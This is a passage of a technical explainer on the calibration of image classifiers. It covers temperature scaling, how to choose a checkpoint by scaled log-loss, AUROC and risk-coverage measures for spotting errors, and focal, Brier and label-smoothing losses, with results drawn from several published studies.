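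actual log-odds = (a/c)·s

The classifier reports log-odds of s. It is perfectly calibrated when c = a, and otherwise dividing its scores by T = c/a calibrates it perfectly. One temperature is enough because the reported log-odds are wrong by the same factor for every input. The refinement error depends only on a, so scaling doesn't change it. For example, a is 3.29 when the error rate is 5%, so if c is 8.2, the correct temperature is 2.5.

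Long training on separable data keeps increasing c, while the direction of the weights converges, and so does a, which depends on it. In this model, T would therefore keep rising while the scaled loss levelled off.

If one class is more common or the means aren't symmetric around zero, the correction also needs an offset. A deep network's logits may not follow this model, so the evidence that one temperature works well for deep networks comes from experiments.

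Ordinary training does not ensure that c equals a. *Rethinking Early Stopping* shows this for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, in the limit of many features and examples. The penalty that minimises calibration error usually differs from the one that minimises refinement error, and the penalty with the lowest total loss is a compromise between them. Choosing the penalty by refinement error and then rescaling lowers log-loss by 2% in one case, with half as many features as examples and a best possible error rate of 10%, and by up to 25% in others. Calibration error reaches its minimum first, as it does in image networks, when most features are about equally useful, but refinement error can reach its minimum first when there are a few good features among many poor ones.

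### The ResNet-50 before and after scaling

Mukhoti and colleagues fitted a temperature of 2.5 to their fully trained ResNet-50. The effect on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images was large:

| | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 4.95% | 4.95% |
| Test log-loss, in nats | 0.412 | 0.204 |
| ECE | 4.35% | 1.35% |
| Images with confidence of 0.99 or more | 9,593 | 733 |
| Errors among them | 315 | 2 |

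About half of the final test loss, 0.208 nats, therefore came from logits that were too large. The share may be slightly higher, because Mukhoti and colleagues chose the temperature with the lowest validation ECE, and one chosen to minimize log-loss could reduce the test loss a little further.

Log-loss on the wrong predictions also fell. Dividing the new total of 0.204 by the error rate gives a mean of at most 4.1 nats, compared with 7.1 to 8.3 before scaling.

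Mukhoti and colleagues did not report scaled losses for earlier checkpoints, so we can't tell from these figures whether the network's information about the classes improved during the last 200 epochs. It probably did, since the test error fell by a third.

### What a single temperature leaves uncorrected

Some confident errors survive scaling. Mukhoti and colleagues show four photographs that the ResNet-50 misclassified:

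| Photograph | Prediction | Confidence before scaling | Confidence after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | Truck | 0.9999 | 0.9611 |
| Airplane | Ship | 0.9973 | 0.8703 |
| Cat | Airplane | 0.9966 | 0.8019 |
| Dog | Bird | 0.9872 | 0.7293 |

Temperature scaling lowers the log-loss on the automobile from at least 9.2 nats to at least 3.2, but anyone relying on the scaled confidence would still accept the answer. If "truck" and "automobile" shared all the probability, lowering the confidence to 0.7 would take a temperature of about 11. That temperature would also lower the confidence of correct predictions, because a real truck with the same logits would get the same confidence.

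Even at T = 2.5, scaling lowers confidence in correct predictions. The network classified 9,278 images correctly with a confidence of 0.99 or more before scaling, but only 731 after. Confidence in four correctly classified examples in the paper fell from 0.9999 to between 0.986 and 0.992. These drops are small, but they matter to anyone who accepts only answers above 0.99.

A low ECE after scaling also doesn't guarantee that the highest confidences are accurate. The 110-layer ResNet from the same study had an ECE of 1.09% at T = 2.8. It gave 1,150 images a confidence of at least 0.99, and its reported accuracy on them was 97.39%. If that figure is right, about 30 of those predictions were wrong, whereas a calibrated network would have made at most 11 or 12 errors.

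The other main weakness is distribution shift. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. In the Gaussian model, suppose a classifier has a 5% error rate and a correctly fitted temperature, and then the spread within each class grows by half, perhaps because a new camera produces noisier pictures. The error rate rises to 14%, and the correct temperature becomes 2.25 times as large. The classifier becomes overconfident because it still uses the old temperature.

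Temperature scaling doesn't necessarily help identify unfamiliar inputs either. Mukhoti and colleagues gave their CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. With the 110-layer ResNet, the probability that a random house number got a higher-entropy prediction than a random CIFAR-10 image was 0.617 before scaling and 0.597 after.

### A different temperature for each input

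Several newer methods choose a temperature for each input. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SMART, which uses a 49-parameter network to compute T from the gap between the input's two largest logits. Like a single temperature, a per-input temperature leaves every predicted class unchanged.

The gap is a sensible input because it limits which temperatures can produce a given confidence. For a gap G, K classes and a target confidence p above one half, T must lie between G / ln((K − 1)/S) and G / ln(1/S), where S = 1/p − 1. With ten classes, a gap of 10 and a target of 0.8, that range is 2.8 to 7.2. The largest logit alone does not limit T. The range widens as the gap grows, because both ends are proportional to G, although the paper states that it narrows.

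SMART reduces ECE considerably, especially for vision transformers:

| Network and data | ECE without scaling | One temperature | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.34% | 1.38% | 0.76% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.53% | 5.61% | 1.37% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.65% | 2.17% | 0.52% |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer), ImageNet | 5.62% | 3.60% | 0.48% |

Part of this improvement comes from the training target. SMART's small network is trained to minimise a smoothed version of ECE, while the usual temperature is fitted to minimise log-loss. When Guo, Tao and colleagues trained SMART on log-loss instead, its ECE for the vision transformer was 3.62%, hardly better than the 3.73% they got with a single temperature fitted on log-loss. For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, SMART trained on log-loss still had a much lower ECE than a single temperature, 0.93% against 2.04%.

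Log-loss and ECE can also conflict as targets. In a run with another vision transformer, log-loss kept falling for 80 epochs, but ECE started to rise after epoch 30. Log-loss is better for diagnosing a training run because the split into calibration and refinement error holds for proper losses, and ECE isn't one.

SMART also had a low ECE on shifted data, such as 0.92% for a ResNet-50 on sketches of the ImageNet classes. But a single temperature lowered the ECE on the same sketches from 22.32% to 2.06%, even though the network needed only a mild correction on ordinary photographs. This suggests the temperatures were fitted to sketches as well. If so, the result doesn't show how well a correction learned on photographs carries over to sketches.

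SMART also can't separate confident errors from correct predictions, because an automobile misclassified as a truck gets the same temperature as a real truck with the same gap between its two largest logits. Guo, Tao and colleagues add that the gap may be too crude a measure when the uncertainty is spread over many classes.

### Which checkpoint to keep

Mukhoti and colleagues compared several stopping rules on their ResNet-50 run, using the validation set to choose the epoch. The last row adds the result of temperature scaling:

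| Rule | Epoch | Test error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation ECE | 151 | 7.34% | 1.69% |
| Lowest validation log-loss | 153 | 6.69% | 2.28% |
| Lowest validation error | 344 | 5.00% | 4.46% |
| Full run | 350 | 4.95% | 4.35% |
| Full run, then T = 2.5 | 350 | 4.95% | 1.35% |

Without scaling, the network from epoch 151 is better calibrated than the final one but makes 239 more errors on the test set. With scaling, the final network has both a lower ECE and fewer errors than the unscaled network from epoch 151. Scaling might also have improved the ECE at epoch 151, but it couldn't have corrected any of the extra errors.

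*Rethinking Early Stopping* tests a further rule, which keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation log-loss after scaling. The experiments used an 18-layer ResNet and a Wide ResNet (a network with more filters per layer), trained for 300 epochs and ten times on each dataset. SVHN is a collection of house-number photographs. The table gives the average test log-loss, and every chosen checkpoint went through temperature scaling before the test:

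| Network and data | Lowest log-loss | Lowest error | Lowest log-loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| Wide ResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

The new rule was best or tied for best in every row, but the gains were modest. Compared with stopping at the lowest unscaled loss, it reduced log-loss by 2% to 4% on the two CIFAR datasets and by less than 1% on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, its advantage over stopping at the lowest error was within statistical uncertainty. Compared with the unscaled-loss rule, it improved accuracy by about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and hardly changed it on the other datasets.

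The ResNet-18 described earlier was trained without weight decay to exaggerate the gap between the epochs at which calibration and refinement error reached their minima.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* used 196 tabular datasets, with two kinds of neural network and with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, choosing the checkpoint and training settings by the scaled loss usually lowered test log-loss. Choosing by accuracy often gave a poor log-loss, even after scaling. Training tended to stop earliest with the unscaled loss, later with the scaled loss, and late with accuracy.

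The results were noisy on smaller datasets, and the advantage became clear at about 10,000 examples, of which 1,600 were used for validation. The rule fits a temperature to each of many checkpoints and compares them, so with a small validation set it can easily pick one that only looks good by chance. Fitting the temperature and measuring the scaled loss on the same validation data caused no visible harm, and five-fold cross-validation, which uses separate data for the two steps, did no better.

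According to *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Ranjan and colleagues had already observed in 2024 that choosing the epoch by the loss after such corrections gives large improvements, both for image classifiers and for instruction-tuned language models. They noticed that the corrected loss changes differently during training from the uncorrected loss, but did not connect this difference with refinement error.

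### Should one stop at the lowest loss or the lowest error?

Soudry and colleagues advise watching the validation error rather than the validation loss. A more recent paper, *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), seems to support the opposite advice, since it proves that stopping early gives accurate probabilities and training to the limit does not.

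The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with at least as many dimensions as there are training examples. Each label is random, with log-odds that are a linear function of the input with true weights w*, so no classifier can predict labels perfectly on new data. But there are enough dimensions that some weight vector fits every training label, including those that came out as the less likely class. Gradient descent then makes the weights grow without limit while their direction settles.

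For every problem of this kind, there is a stopping time at which the expected log-loss on new data gets as close to the best possible value as one likes, given enough training examples. The predicted probabilities then approach the true ones. The proof uses the first step at which the training loss is no higher than that of a simplified version of w*. Nobody knows w* in practice, so the theorem doesn't give a way to find this step, and the practical substitute is to choose a stopping time using a validation set.

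If training never stops, the expected log-loss goes to infinity, because the growing weights push every predicted probability towards 0 or 1 while the labels remain uncertain. The calibration error, which Wu and colleagues define as the average squared difference between the predicted and the true probability, stays above a positive constant.

These results are compatible with Soudry and colleagues' advice because the error rate doesn't depend on the size of the weights, whereas log-loss and calibration do. The advice suits people who need only the predicted class. Wu and colleagues are mainly concerned with the probabilities, which are unusable at the end of such a run unless rescaled.

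Long training can also raise the error rate. Wu and colleagues simulated a problem with 2,000 features and 1,000 training examples, and both log-loss and error on new data rose once the model had fitted all the noisy labels. They also proved that, for some problems of this kind, the error rate of any classifier that fits all the training labels exceeds the best possible rate by at least a constant divided by √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. Increasing n from a thousand to a million, with the number of features growing alongside, lowers this bound by only 29%. Early stopping can come close to the best error rate with far fewer examples.

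This is also consistent with the advice, since a validation error curve would show the rise and lead to an early stop. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, which may be why fitting all of them did little harm to the error rate in Soudry and colleagues' 4,000-epoch run.

Temperature scaling can repair only part of the damage in the noisy problem, because it corrects the size of the weights but not their direction. Calibration in the usual sense requires the probabilities to be right on average over all inputs given the same probability, and rescaling can often come close to that. Wu and colleagues require them to be right for each input. If fitting noisy labels has turned the weights away from w*, then at every temperature some inputs get too high a probability and others too low.

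## Checking whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones

Many people use a classifier's confidence only to decide which answers to distrust. A hospital, for example, might accept a network's most confident readings of scans and send the rest to a doctor. This works at any overall level of confidence, as long as confidence is lower on wrong answers than on right ones. Entropy on the wrong answers can therefore fall a long way without harming such a user, provided entropy on the right answers falls as much.

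### Two measures of separation

To compute the AUROC for errors, pair every right prediction with every wrong one and count the pairs in which the right prediction has the higher confidence. With n_R right and n_W wrong predictions,

AUROC = (pairs in the correct order + half the tied pairs) / (n_R × n_W)

A value of 1 means every right answer was given higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance.

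The risk-coverage curve also describes this ranking. Coverage is the share of predictions the user accepts, starting with the most confident, and risk is the error rate among them. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives the example of an 18-layer ResNet with about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. At a coverage of 0.8, its risk is only about 0.5%.

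Suppose a two-class network gets the same four inputs right and the same two wrong at an early and a late checkpoint. The table gives its confidences, with two possible versions of the late checkpoint:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | AUROC | Risk when accepting four of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.60 | 1 | 0% |
| Late, order kept | 0.999, 0.998, 0.995, 0.99 | 0.97, 0.95 | 1 | 0% |
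| Late, order lost | 0.999, 0.998, 0.98, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.97 | 0.625 | 25% |

In the version that keeps the order, the errors' mean entropy falls from 0.64 to 0.17 nats and their mean log-loss rises from 1.06 to 3.25. Raising the cut-off from 0.75 to 0.98 is enough to separate the right answers from the errors, even though this is a bad case by the curves in the earlier sections. A cut-off left at 0.75 would accept both errors, so it needs resetting for every new checkpoint. In the version that loses the order, the error has higher confidence than the right answer in three of the eight pairs, and no cut-off can accept all four right answers without also accepting an error.

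In 32-bit arithmetic, a confidence rounds to exactly 1 when the other classes together have less than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the probability, so all such predictions tie. Ranking by ln(c / (1 − c)), where c is the confidence, gives the same order without these ties if it is computed directly from the logits.

### What a temperature can and cannot repair

With two classes, confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−G/T)), where G is the gap between the logits and T is the temperature. A larger gap means higher confidence at every T, so temperature scaling can't change the ranking of inputs by confidence or the AUROC.

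With more classes, confidence depends on the gap between the top logit and each of the others, and two inputs can trade places:

| | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A, with one close rival | 10, 6, 0 | 0.982 | 0.876 |
| Input B, with two equal rivals | 5, 0, 0 | 0.987 | 0.859 |

The higher temperature makes the pair's order wrong if A is wrong and B is right, and corrects it if A is right and B is wrong.

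In real networks, temperature scaling can raise or lower AUROC, but the change is usually small. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, tested three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A temperature fitted on validation data lowered AUROC in all six cases, by 0.002 to 0.018. Even the temperature that maximized AUROC, chosen using the test labels, raised it by at most 0.0024.

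Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling instead raised AUROC for most of the 523 ImageNet classifiers they examined. The results are compatible because the ImageNet models that lost AUROC tended to be overconfident, with a fitted T above 1, and the CIFAR networks were overconfident too. So temperature scaling is unlikely to improve the ranking when confidence has grown too high.

### When accuracy rises and AUROC falls

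Zhu and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. Test accuracy kept rising, but AUROC fell in the last part of the run. They call this "reliable overfitting" and say it also occurs with other networks and datasets. They show the decline as a plotted curve. As a rough guide to its importance, the finished network had an AUROC of 0.901, compared with 0.941 for a version trained with their remedy, described below.

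This decline could have a harmless cause, related to the regrouping effect that distorts the wrong group's averages. For example, a network might have four right answers with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.90, and two wrong ones with 0.97 and 0.60, giving an AUROC of 0.75. If it then corrects the 0.60 error without changing any confidences or other answers, AUROC drops to 0.40, because the remaining error has higher confidence than three of the five right answers. But the risk-coverage curve stays the same up to five accepted answers and improves at six.

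In 2019, Ding and colleagues used the reverse of this process to argue against AUROC. They turned a model's least confident right answers into errors without changing their confidence, and AUROC rose as accuracy fell. Galil and colleagues reply that a prediction is unlikely to change while its confidence stays exactly the same. That seems reasonable when comparing different models, but less so for neighbouring checkpoints of one model. If the probability of the true class rises from 0.49 to 0.51 in a two-class problem, the prediction changes while the confidence stays at 0.51.

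They also argue that a model altered until its AUROC reaches 1 is more useful, because its user can accept every answer above some cut-off without risk. This argument fails because the original model would accept exactly the same answers with the same cut-off.

Their data give a better reason to think that AUROC doesn't favour inaccurate models in general. Across the 523 classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC was also the fourth most accurate. Within families of similar models, however, the correlation ranged from −0.96 for seven ResNeXts (a variant of ResNet) to 1 for nine versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with written labels. All of these models had finished training, so the near-zero overall correlation is little help in predicting how AUROC changes during a single run.

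When AUROC falls between checkpoints, comparing their risk at a few fixed coverages, such as 50%, 80% and 95%, helps show whether the fall matters. If the risk hasn't risen at any of them, the network has probably just corrected its easier errors. Zhu and colleagues don't make this comparison, so part of the decline they report may be harmless.

Coverage also matters when comparing finished models. Galil and colleagues compare EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, with a less accurate vision transformer. At any coverage below 50%, the transformer is more than 95% accurate on its most confident answers. EfficientNet-V2-XL can't reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, because too many of its errors are among its most confident answers.

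### Calibration methods can make errors harder to find

One might expect a method that reduces overconfidence to make errors easier to spot. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested this with several training methods, including:

- mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels
- label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability away from the true class
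- focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well

For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, mixup lowered ECE from 4.14% to 2.97% and focal loss lowered it to 1.60%. None of the three improved AUROC:

| Training method | AUROC | Share of errors accepted when the cut-off accepts 95% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.908 | 45.0% |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 41.2% |
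| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 44.8% |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 45.9% |

In the last column, however, label smoothing is no worse than cross-entropy for a user who wants to accept nearly all the right answers, and mixup may be slightly better. Most of the AUROC lost to label smoothing must therefore come from stricter cut-offs, where the user accepts only the most confident answers and more of them are wrong than with cross-entropy.

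Label smoothing did less harm on CIFAR-100, where it lowered the same network's AUROC from 0.850 to 0.829. Focal loss did little harm on either dataset. Zhu and colleagues also report worse error detection on ImageNet.

Their explanation is that these methods lower confidence on all predictions, including correct ones. The 2024 paper adds that this removes information about how hard each example is. If the classifier gives both an easy photograph and a difficult one a confidence near 0.9, the user can't tell from confidence which prediction is more likely to be right.

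### The flat-minima remedy

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose looking for a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. They reason that if an answer stays right under such changes, its class must score well above the others, so confidence should separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly. They also give a theoretical bound, but it concerns the expected error on new data and not the ranking of confidences, so the case for the remedy rests on experiments.

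It combines two existing techniques. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

ε = ρ × gradient / length of the gradient

It then computes the gradient at this worse point and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights from many steps late in training.

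The table shows ordinary training followed by the combined method. WRN-28-10 is a wide 28-layer ResNet, and Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Network and data | AUROC | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.901 → 0.941 | 94.3% → 94.4% | 3.83% → 0.45% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.931 → 0.957 | 95.9% → 96.6% | 2.50% → 0.57% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.849 → 0.874 | 73.3% → 75.6% | 14.98% → 2.30% |
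| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.885 → 0.899 | 80.8% → 82.2% | 7.10% → 5.84% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.862 → 0.877 | 66.0% → 68.5% | 10.14% → 4.85% |

The first row is the most convincing because accuracy hardly changed, so the higher AUROC can't simply reflect a different number of errors. The area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average risk over all coverages, also fell from 0.0095 to 0.0053. With the remedy, AUROC kept improving until the end of training. Stopping early would also have avoided the decline, but accuracy would have been considerably lower.

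The gains were smaller on the harder datasets. On CIFAR-10 test images damaged in ways such as added noise or blur, the ResNet's average AUROC rose from 0.799 to 0.852.

Anyone who has saved checkpoints can try a version that takes less compute. Averaging the ResNet-110's weights from all epochs after epoch 100, without SAM, gave an AUROC of 0.937 and an accuracy of 94.5% on CIFAR-10. Networks with batch normalisation usually need their running statistics recomputed after averaging.

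### Recalibrating suspected errors separately

If a wrong answer and a right answer have the same logits, a method needs information from outside the logits to tell them apart. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) gets this information from similar images.

For each input, the method finds the 20 nearest neighbours in a held-out set, measured by the network's features. It uses the probabilities the network gave to those neighbours' true classes to set a local standard for which classes are plausible. If the predicted class is the only plausible one, the method accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it flags the prediction as a possible error.

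Both groups then go through isotonic regression, which replaces each probability with a value from a fitted curve that never decreases. For trusted predictions, the curve follows the observed class frequencies. For suspected errors, the target for a class with probability p is instead

β × p + (1 − β) / K

where K is the number of classes and β lies between 0 and 1. A lower β pulls the prediction closer to an even spread.

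The method's weak point is how it selects suspect predictions. With one pretrained network (BiT) on CIFAR-10, it flagged 14.5% of the test predictions as suspect, but 67% of those were right. The published group sizes and accuracies imply that the flagged predictions included about 55% of all errors. With another network (CoAtNet), they included only about 11%.

Gharoun and colleagues call a prediction certain if its entropy is below a chosen fraction of the maximum, ln K. The table gives their results for BiT on CIFAR-10 as shares of all test predictions:

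| Method | Entropy cut-off | Certain but wrong | Certain and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.5 | 2.3% | 77.9% |
| Ordinary isotonic regression | 0.5 | 4.3% | 85.3% |
| Separate recalibration | 0.5 | 2.4% | 79.1% |
| Ordinary isotonic regression | 0.4 | 2.6% | 80.4% |

At a cut-off of 0.5, separate recalibration nearly halves the confident errors left by ordinary isotonic regression, but it also makes about three right answers uncertain for every confident error it removes. Ordinary isotonic regression with a stricter cut-off of 0.4 gives almost the same trade-off, so separate recalibration adds very little on this dataset. On CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, separate recalibration seems to leave slightly more right answers confident at the same rate of confident errors.

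Gharoun and colleagues acknowledge that the method also lowers confidence in some right answers. Their entropy plots have a second peak at high entropy among correctly classified images, which they attribute to right answers that the method wrongly flagged as likely errors. ECE was also higher than with ordinary isotonic regression, at 3.59% against 0.53% for BiT on CIFAR-10. They accept this as part of the design, since the method deliberately lowers confidence below the flagged group's actual accuracy.

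### Reading ECE and AUROC together

ECE and AUROC can rank two models in opposite orders. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95, so its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. Model B is right only 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong. Its ECE is 0.4, but its AUROC is 1, and an investor who ignores every prediction at 0.4 never makes a bad trade. An investor who must act on every prediction would do much better with model A.

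Neither AUROC nor ECE can substitute for the other. Among the 523 real classifiers, models with a higher AUROC tended to have a lower ECE, with a rank correlation of −0.44. But in one family of 28 transformers (XCiT), the correlation was 0.76, so the models whose confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones were generally the worst calibrated.

Small changes in AUROC may be noise. With 500 errors and an AUROC near 0.9, the standard error is roughly 0.005 to 0.01, and resampling the same inputs for both checkpoints gives a better estimate of the uncertainty in the difference. If a change is larger than that, its meaning depends on what ECE did over the same epochs:

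| ECE | AUROC | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady or rises | Confidence is too high overall, but errors are as easy to find as before | Fit a temperature if the probabilities matter; otherwise reset the cut-off |
| Rises | Falls | Confidence is too high, and errors may also be harder to find | Compare risk at fixed coverages; if it has risen, try weight averaging or an earlier checkpoint, since a temperature is unlikely to help |
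| Steady or falls | Falls | Average confidence is no further from accuracy, but the ranking may be worse, as with label smoothing | Don't choose this checkpoint on ECE alone if users will reject doubtful answers; compare risk at the coverage they need |
| Steady or falls | Steady or rises | Neither calibration nor ranking shows damage | Keep training if accuracy is still improving, but also watch the log-loss of wrong answers |

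## Changing the loss or the optimiser to restrain confident errors

Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence after training. Changing the training itself can make the logits grow less. The best-studied way is to replace cross-entropy with focal loss, originally proposed for object detection, where easy examples can outweigh the difficult ones.

### How focal loss changes the updates

If the network gives the true class a probability p, then

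focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ ln p

When γ = 0, this is ordinary cross-entropy. For larger γ, the factor (1 − p)^γ shrinks the loss on examples the network already classifies well.

Both losses depend on the weights only through p, so their gradients differ only by a factor. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to p is −1/p. By the product rule, the slope of focal loss is −g/p, where

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γ·p·(1 − p)^(γ−1)·ln p

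For γ = 3:

| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Gradient factor g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.679 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.087 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |

With γ = 3, focal loss gives a 29% larger gradient than cross-entropy on an example at p = 0.1, but only 0.4% of the cross-entropy gradient at p = 0.9. The ratio of the two gradients crosses 1 at p = 0.37 for γ = 1 and at about 0.25 for γ = 3. Very large values of γ don't work. With γ = 7, less than 5% of the gradient is left at p = 0.5, so training can stall while predictions are still uncertain.

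Focal loss slows the growth of the logits but doesn't stop it, because the loss reaches zero only at p = 1. With two classes, when the correct class's logit leads by a large m, 1 − p and −ln p are both about e^(−m), so the focal loss is about e^(−(γ+1)m). The argument that gave m ≈ ln t for cross-entropy on separable data then gives m ≈ ln t / (γ + 1) for focal loss. With γ = 3, the lead grows a quarter as fast.

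The difference is larger in practice because most people also use weight decay, which opposes the gradient. In the earlier one-weight example, cross-entropy with a penalty of λ = 0.0005 gave a confidence of 0.997. With the same penalty, focal loss with γ = 3 gives 0.87.

Mukhoti and colleagues also let γ depend on the example. They derived a formula for the γ that makes g cross 1 at any chosen probability, picked 0.25, and simplified the result to γ = 5 if p is below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. This schedule, called FLSD-53, gives larger updates than cross-entropy to badly misclassified training examples and smaller ones to nearly all the rest.

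### What happened on CIFAR-10

Mukhoti and colleagues repeated their ResNet-50 run with focal loss at γ = 1, 2 and 3. Log-loss on the wrong test predictions rose much less after epoch 150 than with cross-entropy, and the average test log-loss stayed low. Log-loss on the correct predictions was higher than with cross-entropy throughout, because the network was less confident in them too.

The last layer's weights changed in size as the gradient factor would suggest. Early on, when many training examples had a low p, the weights were larger under focal loss. Between epochs 150 and 250 the order reversed, and the cross-entropy network ended with the largest weights. The features entering that layer were largest under cross-entropy from the start, and were smaller at higher γ. Logits depend on both the weights and the features, so the weights alone would have been a misleading guide to logit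 size in the early epochs.

The table compares the finished networks with two alternatives discussed below:

| Training loss | Test error | ECE | Log-loss | Temperature | ECE after scaling | Log-loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.95% | 4.35% | 0.412 | 2.5 | 1.35% | 0.204 |
| Focal, γ = 1 | 4.93% | 3.42% | 0.227 | 1.6 | 1.08% | 0.176 |
| Focal, γ = 3 | 5.25% | 1.48% | 0.184 | 1.1 | 1.42% | 0.183 |
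| Focal, FLSD-53 | 4.98% | 1.55% | 0.176 | 1.1 | 0.95% | 0.174 |
| Label smoothing | 5.29% | 2.96% | 0.277 | 0.9 | 1.67% | 0.277 |
| Brier loss | 5.00% | 1.82% | 0.187 | 1.1 | 1.08% | 0.184 |

FLSD-53 cut the ECE by almost two thirds and left the error rate almost unchanged. Dividing its log-loss by its error rate shows that its wrong predictions had an average log-loss of at most 3.5 nats, compared with 7.1 to 8.3 nats under cross-entropy.

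It also reduced the conflict over when to stop training. Validation log-loss was lowest at epoch 266 instead of 153. Test error at that point was 5.34% instead of 6.69%, and ECE was 1.33%.

The focal-loss network also made more correct high-confidence predictions after recalibration. With a temperature of only 1.1, it gave 1,427 test images a confidence of 0.99 or more and misclassified about one of them. The cross-entropy network, with a temperature of 2.5, gave 733 images that level of confidence and misclassified two.

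### Does focal loss work by raising entropy?

Mukhoti and colleagues explain part of the improvement by a link between focal loss and entropy. For γ ≥ 1, Bernoulli's inequality gives (1 − p)^γ ≥ 1 − γp. Multiplying both sides by −ln p, which is never negative, gives

focal loss ≥ −ln p − γ·(−p ln p)

The term −p ln p is the true class's share of the predictive entropy H. The whole entropy is at least as large, so

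focal loss ≥ cross-entropy − γH

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy minus a term that grows with the entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues reason that lowering the focal loss therefore also tends to raise the entropy.

The bound is too loose to support much of that argument. Even its tighter first form is negative once p exceeds 1/γ. With γ = 3 and p above one third, it guarantees only that focal loss exceeds a negative number, which is true of any non-negative loss. The two sides of the bound also have different minima. An actual entropy bonus would always stop training short of certainty, whereas focal loss on a single-label example is lowest at p = 1, where the entropy is zero.

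The curves also offer only limited support for the idea that focal loss works mainly by adding entropy. Entropy on the wrong test predictions was consistently higher under focal loss, but only slightly, while log-loss on the same predictions differed a great deal.

A restrained logit scale explains both observations better. When predictions are nearly certain, a large difference in logit scale can produce only a small difference in entropy. With two classes, for example, lowering the confidence in a wrong answer from 0.9999 to 0.99 halves the log-loss, from 9.2 to 4.6 nats, but raises the entropy by only 0.055 nats.

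The entropy gap may have been more than marginal by the end of training. The focal-loss network gave 46.3% of the test images a confidence of 0.99 or more, and it was right on 99.57% of those images. It therefore made about 20 errors with that much confidence, compared with 315 for the cross-entropy network.

Mukhoti and colleagues' simpler, two-input logistic model shows the effect of weight scale on its own. When trained with focal loss at γ = 1, it had the same decision regions as with cross-entropy, but much smaller weights and much lower confidence in the misclassified points.

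### Label smoothing, the Brier loss and weight decay

Label smoothing gives the logits a finite target. Mukhoti and colleagues set the true class's target to 0.95 and divided the remaining 0.05 among the other nine classes. The loss is then lowest when the true logit leads each of the others by ln(0.95 / 0.0056), or about 5.1, and a larger lead raises the training loss. In the table above, label smoothing lowered the ECE to 2.96%, but temperature scaling could not reduce its log-loss of 0.277. The cross-entropy network had a lower log-loss of 0.204 after temperature scaling.

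The Brier loss is the Brier score used as a training loss. With two classes, its gradient is 4p(1 − p) times that of cross-entropy, where p is the probability given to the correct class. The updates therefore shrink as p approaches 1, much as with focal loss. They also shrink as p approaches 0, so badly misclassified examples have little influence. That may be why the Brier loss did worse than cross-entropy on some harder tasks. Its error on Tiny-ImageNet was 53.2%, against 49.8% for cross-entropy, and a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 was 2.4 points less accurate with the Brier loss.

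On CIFAR-10, however, the Brier loss came close to FLSD-53, and it has no γ to choose. Mukhoti and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the calibration errors and found FLSD-53 significantly better than most alternatives, but not significantly better than the Brier loss.

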